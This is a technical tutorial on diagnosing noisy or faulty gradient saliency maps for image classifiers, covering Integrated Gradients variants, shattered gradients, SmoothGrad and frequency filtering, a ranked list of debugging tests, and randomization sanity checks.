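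IG needed far fewer steps on a weather model. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) applied it to a graph network that forecasts the weather six hours ahead, using the average climate as the baseline. They measured the residual, and the correlation between maps computed with m and 2m steps, for 50 random predictions and for the 50 predictions with the largest errors. With four steps, IG accounted for a median of 96% of the change in output in the high-error group, and the maps with four and eight steps were well correlated. The residual at four steps still sometimes exceeded 5%, so they advise using eight where a GPU is available.

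They also examined two forecasts for Hurricane Laura (August 2020), using 64 steps as the reference. Four steps recovered 99.4% of the change for temperature and 98.8% for precipitation. Two of the ten most important inputs for temperature swapped ranks, and a few attributions in the precipitation map were slightly too small. The model copies the latest value of the predicted variable to its output, so much of the function is probably close to linear, and for a linear function the gradient at a single point gives the exact integral. Four steps would be a poor default for an image classifier.

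### Flat stretches of the path

Gradients that cancel still affect the attributions when the integral is exact. An example is f = 1 − exp(−5x₁) + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, again with every feature going from 0 to 1. Over the last 40% of the path, the output rises by only 0.04, but x₂ gets an attribution of 0.2 and x₃ gets −0.2. Thousands of such pixels in an image produce a speckled saliency map.

In 2020, Miglani and colleagues showed that the flat part of the path outweighs the rising part in ImageNet classifiers. They also compared the directions of the maps from the two parts. For Inception-v3, the full IG map had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the map from the flat part and 0.63 with the map from the rising part. The two partial maps had a similarity of only 0.26. Their remedy, Left IG, stops the integral where the logit has completed 90% of its rise.

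Left IG maps, which cover only the rising part of the path, were also somewhat more stable, but they still changed considerably. When the only change to the input was random noise of up to 0.05 per normalized pixel value, Inception-v3's Left IG map changed by up to 53% of its own size. The full map changed by up to 57%, and the flat part's map by up to 67%.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (IDG) replaces the cutoff with a continuous weight. It multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output along the path, so gradients contribute nothing where the output is flat. It also places more points where the output rises fastest. The paper tested 5,000 ImageNet images by adding or deleting the highest-ranked pixels first and averaging the class probability. For ResNet-101, the insertion score (higher is better) was 0.498 with IG, 0.535 with Left IG and 0.592 with IDG. The deletion score (lower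 is better) was 0.181 with IG, 0.148 with Left IG and 0.108 with IDG.

A separate comparison on ResNet-101 shows how much each change contributed:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| IG, even steps | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| IG, adaptive steps | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| IDG, even steps | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| IDG, adaptive steps | 0.586 | 0.110 |

Moving the points matters less than the weight, but it also improved ordinary IG, so some of the apparent saturation noise in 50-step IG maps may be integration error.

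*IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) instead changes each step of the sum. It splits the step into a part along the gradient and a part along which the output doesn't change, called the noise direction, and keeps only the first part. If d is the change in output over a step, feature i receives gᵢ²d/‖g‖², where g is the gradient at the start of the step. IDGI improved the insertion scores of IG, Guided IG and BlurIG on all 11 ImageNet classifiers tested. For IG on Inception-v3, the score rose from 0.348 to 0.478.

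The shares in each IDGI step add up to d, so the residual is zero at any step count and only the doubling test can check convergence. In the three-feature example, a single step gives scores of 0.974, 0.010 and 0.010, while the converged scores are 0.798, 0.098 and 0.098. *Strengthening Interpretability* found that IDGI's scores vary more with the number of steps than those of the methods it modifies.

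### Noise or part of the definition

These are the exact results of each method for the same function, worked out from the formulas:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.993 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0.993 |
| Left IG | 0.894 | 0.224 | −0.224 | 0.894 |
| IDG | 2.500 | 0.497 | −0.497 | 2.500 |
| IDGI | 0.798 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.993 |

The features don't interact here, so deleting each one changes the output by exactly its IG attribution. x₂ and x₃ do contribute to the output, but all three alternatives shrink their attributions relative to that of x₁. IDGI squares the gradient, which discards its sign, so it gives x₃ a positive score even though x₃ lowers the output. It can also give a nonzero score to a pixel that has the same value in the baseline and the input, which IG never does.

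IDG's attributions sum to the integral of the squared slope of the output along the path, so doubling the output quadruples every attribution. According to the paper, IDG keeps IG's properties, including completeness, when the output never falls along the path. But completeness fails in this example, even though the output never falls.

Left IG has a clearer interpretation because it is exactly IG for the faded image at the cutoff. The map explains how the network reached 90% of its final logit on that faded image, but does not cover the rest of the path.

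*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) gives ∫(1 − w)f′ dα as the amount that any weighting w(α) of the path removes from the sum, where f′ is again the slope of the output. If the weight differs from 1 only where the output is level, the sum stays the same even though the individual attributions change. Checking completeness therefore can't show whether the discarded gradients were noise.

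Their own method averages IG over baselines along the path, which is the same as weighting each gradient by α. They prove that this cuts the variance from random gradient noise to a third. But for a linear function, it also halves the attributions, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the signal. The method also gives the most weight to the end of the path, where image classifiers tend to be saturated.

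Changing the path instead of the weights preserves completeness, so the attributions still sum to the change in output, but it divides that change differently among the pixels. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the speckle to the straight path, which introduces fine detail at the same rate as coarse structure, and uses a path that introduces the coarse structure first.

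Discarding flat stretches therefore removes part of IG's definition. The insertion and deletion results show that this often gives a better ranking of the pixels that lead to a classifier's decision. They don't show that the discarded attributions were false, because a method can do well on a ranking test while leaving out small or opposing contributions. Full IG is the better starting point for explaining the whole score, and summing its attributions over small regions cancels much of the speckle without changing the method. Deleting only the positive specks, and then only the negative ones, tests whether they matter. If the output changes by roughly the amounts IG assigns, the model uses them.

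## Telling a rough model from a faulty computation

The plain gradient has no integration error because it doesn't use a path, but its map can be speckled even when it is computed correctly. The roughness then comes from the function that the network computes. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x) is a straight line with a small ripple. The ripple changes the output by at most 0.01, but it adds between −2 and 2 to the slope, which therefore ranges from −1 to 3. Changing x by 0.016, or four gray levels out of 255, can take the slope from one extreme to the other. A ReLU network can approximate such a curve closely with short straight segments.

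### Shattered gradients

Each linear region of a ReLU network corresponds to one combination of on and off ReLUs. A large image classifier has millions of ReLUs, so a change to the image too small to see can switch hundreds of them. If the gradients at nearby inputs are almost unrelated, the gradient is called shattered.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) coined the term while studying why very deep networks are hard to train. They built untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per hidden layer, and computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope varied like a random walk, so neighboring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

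Their explanation counts the paths through a network with L layers of N units:

1. The gradient adds up the products of the weights along every active path, meaning a path on which every ReLU is on. There are Nᴸ paths in all.
2. A typical input turns on half the units in each layer, which leaves a share of 2⁻ᴸ of the paths active. If the weights are random with mean 0 and variance 2/N, each product has variance (2/N)ᴸ. The gradient's variance is therefore Nᴸ · 2⁻ᴸ · (2/N)ᴸ = 1.
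3. Two typical inputs share a quarter of the units in each layer. Only paths active for both inputs add to the covariance, which is Nᴸ · 4⁻ᴸ · (2/N)ᴸ = 2⁻ᴸ.

The correlation between the two gradients is thus 0.001 after 10 layers and 6e-8 after 24. Gradients shatter much less in residual networks such as ResNet-50, because skip connections add each block's input to its output. With batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples, the predicted correlation after 100 layers is 0.1. Scaling the blocks' own contributions by 0.1 raises it to 0.7.

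This theory is only an approximate guide to saliency maps, so the roughness of a particular classifier has to be measured. The theory describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the shattering. It also assumes that the two inputs switch ReLUs independently, but two nearly identical photographs share far more than a quarter of their active units. In trained networks, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that depth had little effect on how quickly the high frequencies in a gradient map decay.

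### Scanning the gradient along a short line

The measurement extends the short scan by Smilkov and colleagues, who used a random direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value. Repeating the scan in two number formats also distinguishes roughness in the model from rounding error.

1. Pick 200 evenly spaced points on such a line and store them in fp32. Convert the stored points to fp64 for the second run, so that both runs use exactly the same inputs.
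2. Compute the raw gradient of a logit, or of the difference between two logits, at every point in both formats. The softmax would add a curve of its own.
3. Plot the derivatives of a few pixels, including some bright specks, against the position on the line.

In a ReLU network, the exact gradient plot is a staircase with one step per linear region. Jumps that keep their position and size when the gradient is recomputed in fp64 come from the model, whereas rounding error almost vanishes.

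The two runs may disagree at an isolated point if it is so close to a border between regions that rounding switches a ReLU on or off. Disagreement at many points is more serious, because it means the regions are so small that rounding in the forward pass often selects the wrong one. The fp32 gradient is then unreliable because the model is rough. Gemma-4's bf16 gradients on long prompts seem to have had this problem.

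Halving the spacing between points checks whether the scan has found the individual jumps. If new jumps keep appearing between the old points, the linear regions are narrower than the spacing, and a finite-difference test needs a step shorter than those regions.

### Grids from strides and pooling

Downsampling layers leave a more regular kind of roughness, such as the grid from the earlier filter that was three pixels wide and moved two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). The grid also depends on the filter's weights, as a row of seven pixels shows when the model adds up the filter's three outputs:

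| Filter weights | Gradient for pixels 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |

With equal weights, pixels 3 and 5 count twice. The second filter's larger center weight exactly compensates for this, so the grid disappears except near the edges. A trained network's weights can therefore weaken or strengthen the grid expected from its strides.

Max pooling leaves a less regular pattern, because the gradient goes only to the largest value in each window, and the position of that value varies. For the windows (0.5, 0.6), (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.8), the gradients are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Average pooling would give every input a gradient of 0.5. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found a checkerboard in the gradients of a ResNet-50 after max pooling, and a jump in high-frequency content at each max-pooling layer. An untrained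 copy behaved similarly, so much of the pattern comes from the architecture. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the high frequencies.

A Fourier transform, which splits a saliency map into waves of different frequencies, can confirm that the map contains a grid pattern. A stride of s produces peaks at 1/s cycles per pixel and its multiples. In an image 224 pixels wide, a stride of 2 produces a peak at 112 cycles across the image, and a stride of 4 produces peaks at 56 and 112. A vision transformer that cuts the image into 16-pixel patches can produce peaks at 14, 28 and further multiples of 14. Max pooling produces a broad rise toward the highest frequencies instead of a sharp peak when the maximum values fall at random positions.

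It's best to take the Fourier transform of the squared gradients and average the spectra over many images, because a gradient that changes sign across the image smears the peak. A cruder check without a Fourier transform, for a stride of 2, is to compare the mean squared gradient of the odd columns with that of the even columns. In the interior of the first example above, these means are 4 and 1.

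Both checks should use the raw gradient at the size of the model's input, since resizing can also create a grid. Finite differences on a bright pixel and its dim neighbor then show whether the grid comes from the model or from a faulty computation. If the measured slopes are 2 and 1, the model does depend more on the bright pixel. That is still little evidence about the object, because the grid would stay in place if the photograph moved one pixel to the side.

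### Training the same network again

A correctly computed map may describe one trained network but not others that work equally well. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet-18 classifiers from different random starting weights on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The networks' accuracies ranged only from 87.4% to 89.1%, but their gradient maps differed considerably. For one photograph of a golf ball, two of the networks highlighted areas that barely overlapped with those in the average map.

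They divided the size of the average map by the size of the spread between models, so a ratio below 1 means that the models' differences outweigh what they have in common:

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| IG | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad applied to IG | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 2.363 | 3.171 |

If the models' deviations are independent, a ratio of r corresponds to a cosine similarity of about r²/(1 + r²) between two models' maps. This similarity is roughly 0.26 for the plain gradient on ResNet-18 and 0.85 for Grad-CAM. Thirty maps of pure noise would give a ratio of about 0.18, so the plain gradient's ratio of 0.589 is low but well above the level expected from noise.

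The maps differed partly because of the starting weights and partly because of the random order of the training examples. In a separate comparison, fixing the weights but not the order raised the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.830. In smaller experiments, wider layers made the maps more alike, while extra depth, ReLUs and max pooling made them less alike.

A model with two neighboring pixels as input shows how this can happen without any error. Suppose the two pixels are always equal in the training data. The functions 2x₁, 2x₂, x₁ + x₂ and 6x₁ − 4x₂ then make identical predictions on that data, but their gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (6, −4). The last gradient would look like speckle. Neighboring pixels in photographs are nearly equal, so networks can have very different gradients and still make nearly the same predictions.

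The test requires training a few more copies of the model with new random seeds and comparing their raw gradients for the same image and class. If each copy's gradient passes the finite-difference test but the specks move, the specks depend on the training run. Specks that stay in the same place have a common cause, which may be the image, the architecture or a bug in the shared code, so agreement between models does not prove that a map is right.

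Averaging the maps of many models removes most of this variation. Woerl and colleagues estimate that the ratio improves 5.5-fold with 30 networks and 7-fold with 50. For the plain gradient of a logit, the average map is exactly the gradient of the averaged logits, so it correctly explains the ensemble but is a poor explanation of a single deployed network.

### What SmoothGrad estimates

SmoothGrad averages gradients over inputs instead of models, using n copies of the input with random noise ε of standard deviation σ. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes this sample average from its expected value, the average over infinitely many copies, and each has its own error.

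The sample average differs from the expected value by a random amount that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of copies. In the ripple example, with σ = 0.02, the individual slopes have a standard deviation of 1.41 around a mean of almost exactly 1. Averaging 50 copies leaves an error of about 0.2, and halving that error takes 200 copies. If the straight line had a slope of only 0.1, an average of 50 copies would have the wrong sign about three times in ten. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 copies, but someone checking by eye can miss errors in faint pixels. To measure the error directly, one can compute two averages with separate noise and compare their raw values.

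More copies can't remove the bias. The expected value is the gradient of a different function, f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], where E is the average over the noise. For the ripple, smoothing multiplies the slope's oscillation by exp(−200²σ²/2). This gives an exact trade-off between stability, meaning how little the explanation changes between nearby inputs, and fidelity to the model's own gradient:

| σ | Variation of the smoothed slope between inputs | Typical distance from the true slope |
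|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.22 |
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 1.41 |

The two columns always add up to 1.41, so in this example fidelity falls by as much as stability rises. The trade-off also applies between training runs if each run gives the ripple a different phase. Smoothing then makes the models' explanations agree by removing the part where the models differ.

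Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, far more than 0.02. Noise that large pushes many pixels outside the valid range. A pure white or black pixel falls outside it in half of the copies, while a mid-gray pixel with 15% noise does so in only 0.1%. *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) links these out-of-range samples to extra noise that SmoothGrad introduces, and proposes adapting the sampling. Clipping the values would bias them, darkening a white pixel to 0.94 on average at 15% noise.

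Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) introduced SmoothDiff in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* to reduce the computation that sampling requires. SmoothDiff breaks the expected gradient down across the network and averages only at the non-linearities that cause the shattering. They report a speedup of more than 100 times. With sampling alone, using 100 times as many copies would reduce the random error tenfold.

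Averaging each layer separately can introduce its own bias, because an average of products equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated. For ReLU(ReLU(x)) at x = 0, both ReLUs are on in the same half of the noisy copies, so the average slope is 0.5, but multiplying the two average slopes gives 0.25. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) presents a related method that also avoids repeated sampling, by replacing hard on-off decisions with soft ones during the backward pass. Like SmoothGrad's, both methods' results describe something smoother than the original network.

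### Filtering by frequency

The ripple also shows why gradients exaggerate fine structure. A wave of height A and frequency ω has a maximum slope of Aω, so a shallow, high-frequency ripple can contribute more to the gradient than a deep, low-frequency one. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the gradient as a high-pass filter, which favors high frequencies, and averaging over noisy inputs as a low-pass filter. Together they select a middle band of frequencies that depends on the noise level.

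The brightest pixel can therefore change with σ. The following table is for f = 0.01(sin 10x₁ + sin 50x₂ + sin 200x₃) with all three pixels at 0:

| Explanation | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.000002 | 0 |
| Square root of the average squared gradient, σ = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 1.41 |

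The analysis is wrong for the method in the last row, which is SmoothGrad-Squared apart from the square root. The paper's formula makes this method a band-pass filter too, but squared gradients can't cancel, so the fast ripple in pixel 3 remains the brightest however large the noise is. The paper's pictures show that SmoothGrad-Squared maps of a ResNet-50 did change a lot with the noise level, but this is probably because larger noise reaches other parts of the function, not because the method is a band-pass filter. The paper's rule for an optimal noise level uses the same formula, so only experiments can support it.

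So far, frequency has meant how fast the output oscillates as a pixel's value changes. A saliency map also has spatial frequencies, which measure how fast its brightness varies from one pixel to the next. In their study of complexity and faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the two kinds of frequency are linked in photographs because neighboring pixels are similar.

Muzellec and colleagues filter the spatial frequencies directly. Their method, FORGrad, removes everything above a cutoff from the gradient. They choose the cutoff for each network and explanation method by trying many values on 1,280 images and keeping the one with the best faithfulness score, defined as the insertion score minus the deletion score. These are the scores for a ResNet-50 on another 1,280 images:

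| Method | Original | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| IG | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Average squared gradient | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Variance of the gradient over noisy copies | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The filter takes almost no time. Filtered gradient maps for 100 images took 0.89 seconds, compared with 626 seconds for RISE, which covers random parts of the image and scored 0.41. However, the filter did not improve the last two methods, and its effect was weaker on a vision transformer. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) repeats the explanation that pooling is the likely cause of weak gradient maps, and includes FORGrad in its comparison.

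The gains on this metric are real, but a smoother ranking may score better simply because its top pixels form compact patches. Deleting a compact patch can remove an eye or a wheel, while deleting the same number of scattered pixels leaves the object recognizable. Scores hardly changed on a second metric, which correlates the scores of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them (0.40 before filtering the plain gradient and 0.39 after). Muzellec and colleagues found that this second metric has the opposite bias, since random maps with more high frequencies score higher on it.

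### Noise or a true description

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies carry no information and can be treated as noise. Besides the scores, they show that a filtered gradient predicts changes in the output almost as well as the full gradient does. That result depends on which input changes one tests. In the model 6x₁ − 4x₂, averaging the two neighbors turns the gradient (6, −4) into (1, 1). If both pixels rise by 0.1, the output rises by 0.2, as both gradients predict. If only x₁ rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.6, but the filtered gradient predicts 0.1.

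Mehrpanah and colleagues take the opposite view in the complexity study: grainy maps reflect a network's real reliance on fine detail, and smoothing replaces the network with a surrogate. They measure the resulting "explanation gap" by how far a method shifts the map's average spatial frequency from that of the plain gradient. The table extends the earlier frequency measurements to Grad-CAM and two larger networks, again in units of 10⁻⁴:

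| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| The same, with rounded ReLUs | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.133 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B16) | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.181 |

The paper gives 1.133 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but the gap of 0.130 listed next to it is consistent only with 0.133. SmoothGrad hardly changes the average frequency in the vision transformer or the rounded network.

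A small gap is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two completely different maps can have the same average frequency. Guided backpropagation, for example, has a gap of zero on the rounded network and the vision transformer. This is probably because Captum's version changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, and these networks have none, so the method returned the plain gradient.

Smoothing the kink in the ReLUs before training gives a smooth map without a surrogate, but it doesn't help with a network already in use. It also doesn't necessarily make maps reproducible. When Woerl and colleagues trained VGG-19 networks with a similar smooth activation, the ratio for the plain gradient was still only 0.585.

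Much of the dispute comes from people asking about input changes of different sizes. For f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x), the slope at zero is 3, which correctly predicts a rise of 0.003 over a step of 0.001. Over a step of 0.1, it predicts a rise of 0.3, but the output rises by only 0.109, close to the 0.1 predicted by the smoothed slope of 1. The ripple is a real feature of the model, but it hardly matters over the larger step.

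The same comparison works on a real map. We can subtract the filtered gradient from the full one, move the image in the direction of the remainder, and measure the target logit at several step sizes. If the logit keeps rising about as fast as the gradient predicts until it has changed by a meaningful amount, the model relies on the fine detail, and filtering would hide it. If the rise stops almost immediately, the detail comes from small, rapid fluctuations in the logit. The result may differ between images.

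How much roughness a map should show also depends on its purpose. Anyone checking a deployed classifier for weaknesses needs to see the roughness, because an attacker can exploit it. A pathologist who trains a classifier to learn which tissue features predict an outcome has no use for details that change with the random seed. Woerl and colleagues have this second purpose in mind and stress that variation between models doesn't make any one map wrong. A smoothed map is reasonable for most pictures of which part of an object matters, if the caption gives the noise level or cutoff.

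### Smoothing a faulty map

Smoothing also makes faulty maps tidier. Averaging over 50 noisy copies has these effects on some of the earlier faults:

| Fault | Result after averaging |
|---|---|
| A detached copy of x in x², at x = 3 | The slope is still about 3 instead of 6 |
| Wrong target class | A cleaner map of the wrong class |
| Dropout left on | Variation between runs falls about sevenfold, so the fault is harder to notice |
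| Hidden gradient: the ramp 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, σ = 0.2 | The slope rises only from 0 to 3e-7 |

The ramp stays dark because noise with σ = 0.2, which is 10% of the range from 0 to 2, almost never moves a copy below x = 1, where the slope is nonzero. Noise with σ = 1 would raise the average slope to 0.16, but in a photograph it would destroy most of the image. SmoothGrad can also miss a feature at the top of a symmetric peak, where positive and negative slopes cancel for every σ. Averaging squared gradients avoids that cancellation but loses the sign.

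Low-pass filtering can make rounding error look like an explanation. Removing everything above 10 cycles per image from pure noise in a 224-pixel image leaves soft blobs about 11 pixels across, and rescaling then brings them to full brightness. If a few blobs fall on the object, the map looks convincing. Only the raw values, still around 1e-7 or less, would reveal that it is rounding error.

A finite-difference test can check SmoothGrad, because SmoothGrad's average gradient should match the slope of the smoothed function. The test measures the slope at each noisy copy of the input and averages the slopes. In the x² example, this gives about 6, while the faulty backward pass gives about 3. The noise has to be the same on both sides of each nudge, or the difference between two random images will be much larger than the effect of the nudge.

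## Ordering the tests and checking the repair

Smoothing can make a faulty map look better, so it belongs at the end of a diagnosis. The table lists the tests in the order to run them, from those that need almost no computation to those that need newly trained models.

| Symptom | Test | Result | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1. Print the raw values, the class and the logit margin | Wrong class, non-finite values, or a maximum near 1e-7 | Wrong target, or a display that magnifies tiny numbers | Correct the target; draw related maps on one fixed scale |
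| Shading like the photograph | 2. Plot the gradient before multiplying by the input | The shading disappears | The multiplication | Show the plain gradient too, or try other baselines |
| A map that differs between runs | 3. Repeat the run unchanged | The values differ | Dropout, or a GPU operation with a varying order | Evaluation mode; deterministic operations |
| Blank areas or faint speckle | 4. Rerun both passes in fp64 | Zeros become non-zero, or values nearly vanish | Rounding | Explain the margin; stay in fp64 if memory allows |
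| Any | 5. Compare the gradient with finite differences in fp64 | The slopes disagree | A detached tensor, an accumulated gradient or another code fault | Fix the code |
| Regular grid | 5, on a bright pixel and its dim neighbor | The slopes agree with the gradient | Strides, patches or pooling in the model | None needed; sum over small regions for display |
| Speckled or oversized IG or DeepLIFT scores | 6. Compute the completeness residual; for IG, also double the steps | A residual above 5%, or a map that keeps changing | Too few steps, a point on a kink, or a missing rule | More steps, a better integration rule, or a registered layer |
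| Dark object, bright background | 7. Delete and insert groups of pixels | The output changes far more than slope × change predicts | A hidden gradient | Use IG, or report the ablation effects |
| Speckle that survives tests 1 to 7 | 8. Scan the gradient along a short line in fp32 and fp64 | Jumps in the same places | A rough model | Smooth the map and state the noise level |
| Speckle in a map meant to reveal something about the data | 9. Retrain with new seeds | The specks move | Chance in training | Average over models |

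Tests 1 and 2 use numbers the explanation has already produced, and tests 3 and 4 each repeat the explanation once. Test 5 takes two forward passes per random direction. The residual in test 6 takes two forward passes, but doubling the steps requires rerunning IG. Test 7 takes hundreds of forward passes, the scan takes 400 gradients, and retraining can take days.

The tests are also in this order because some depend on earlier ones. Ablation comes after the slope has been checked because it compares the measured effect with slope × change, which is pointless if the slope is wrong. Finite differences come after the precision test because rounding can turn both the finite difference and the computed gradient into zero. The later tests also need more judgment, since the result of an ablation depends on what replaces the missing pixels, whereas a derivative has one right value.

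A map can have several faults, so the remaining tests are still needed after one is found. If a repair changes the method, for example from the plain gradient to IG, the earlier tests should be run on the new method too.

### A case with two faults

Suppose a model takes two inputs, an object pixel x₁ and a background pixel x₂. Let h = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The three logits are (18h + 0.5x₂, 0, 0), and the first is the target. The input is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). At the input, the target logit is 18.5, and x₁ contributes 18 of that.

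1. **Raw values.** The user explains the target's log-probability in fp32. The gradient is (0, 0), so the map is blank. The margin is 18.5 − ln 2 ≈ 17.8, which is above the fp32 precision cliff of 16.6. A finite-difference test in fp32 would pass here, because the log-probability rounds to 0 on both sides of a small nudge.
2. **Double precision.** In fp64 the gradient is (0, 9.2e-9). After rescaling, x₂ is at full brightness and x₁ is black. The gradient of the logit, (0, 0.5), gives the same picture without the tiny numbers.
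3. **Finite differences.** In fp64 the measured slopes match both gradients, so the code is correct.
4. **Ablation.** Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the logit by 18, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 0.5. Slope × change predicted 0 and 0.5, so the gradient of x₁ is hidden. Inside the model, the two ReLUs contribute slopes of 18 and −18, which cancel.
5. **IG on the logit.** Five midpoint steps give 21.6 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. They sum to 22.1 instead of 18.5, a residual of 19%.
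6. **IG again.** Four steps give 18 and 0.5, and completeness holds.

The five-step error comes from the middle point of the path, where x₁ = 1 and the input to the second ReLU is exactly zero. The software takes the slope there as 0, so it counts this point as part of the ramp. Taking the slope as 1 would give 14.4, which is too low by the same amount. With any odd number m of midpoint steps, one point falls on the kink and the error is 18/m. Doubling from five steps to ten would have exposed the problem, because ten steps also give 18.

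The original map had two faults, rounding in the softmax and a hidden gradient. Repairing only the rounding would have produced a clean, reproducible map that passed the finite-difference test but showed the pixel responsible for 97% of the logit as black.

### Randomizing the model

This model is simple enough that we can show the final scores are right. For a real classifier, nobody knows the right scores, and a map's appearance is poor evidence that its scores are right. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, which uses no model or training data, on ImageNet photographs, and the results looked strikingly like some saliency maps.

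"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed label randomization as well as the weight randomization described earlier. This test shuffles the training labels and trains the same architecture until it has memorized more than 95% of them. A map that stays the same after either change can't explain what the model learned from the data. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps passed, but guided backpropagation failed. After training on shuffled labels, it still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

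The architecture explains some of the surviving structure. In a network with one layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are on. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the saliency map even when the filters are random.

Passing the weight-randomization test is weak evidence that a repair is complete. In the worked case, the map that showed only x₂ would pass, because randomizing the weights would break the exact cancellation that keeps x₁ dark and so change the map.

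*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises the more serious objection that the test favors methods with noisy gradients. The usual measure of similarity between maps, the structural similarity index (SSIM), is close to zero for two unrelated noise patterns. Because the test rewards low similarity, pure noise gets nearly the best possible score.

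Binder and colleagues also show that part of a faithful map should stay the same when layers are randomized from the top down. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, whether trained or random, so the lake should be dark in the maps from before and after randomization. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carried so much of the signal past a randomized layer that the logits from before and after randomization were clearly correlated. Guided backpropagation did poorly under randomization, but it beat the gradient, gradient × input and IG when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect. Randomization can thus rule out a method whose maps don't depend on the weights, but it can't rank the methods that remain.

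Their argument helps with a recent result. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, measured the rank correlation between the original maps and those of a partly randomized model on 40 images:

| Randomized layers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| The above and the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
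| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map regardless of what the classifier learned, which seems too harsh. The correlation drops to 0.32 once the middle blocks are randomized, so the map depends on the trained weights in those blocks. The correlation of 0.26 with the whole network randomized is a better estimate of how much similarity the image and architecture produce by themselves.

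The correlation is sometimes undefined, which shouldn't count as a pass. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), for example, randomizing one driving network made its maps almost constant, which left no ranking to compare.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal hypothesis test with randomized networks as the null hypothesis. One could, for example, measure the share of attribution that falls on the object in the trained network and in 19 randomized copies. Under the null hypothesis, the trained network has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest share. The paper also suggests comparisons with other networks, such as partly trained ones, and describes beating a random network as a low bar.

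### Planting a known bug

Planting a bug can show whether a saliency map would reveal that kind of fault and whether a person reading the map would notice it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The classifier then distinguished empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

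The paper compares the maps of 15 methods with a mask that covers only the background, using SSIM, where 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and the variance of the gradient over noisy copies scored below 0.08. With a second mask, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The paper concludes that the methods detect the bug, but the second mask is weaker evidence than these high scores suggest. Its weights come from an attribution map of the empty background, so a method that makes the same mistake on both pictures can still score well.

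The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. After the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabeled picture closely resembled the map from a model trained with the correct label (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99).

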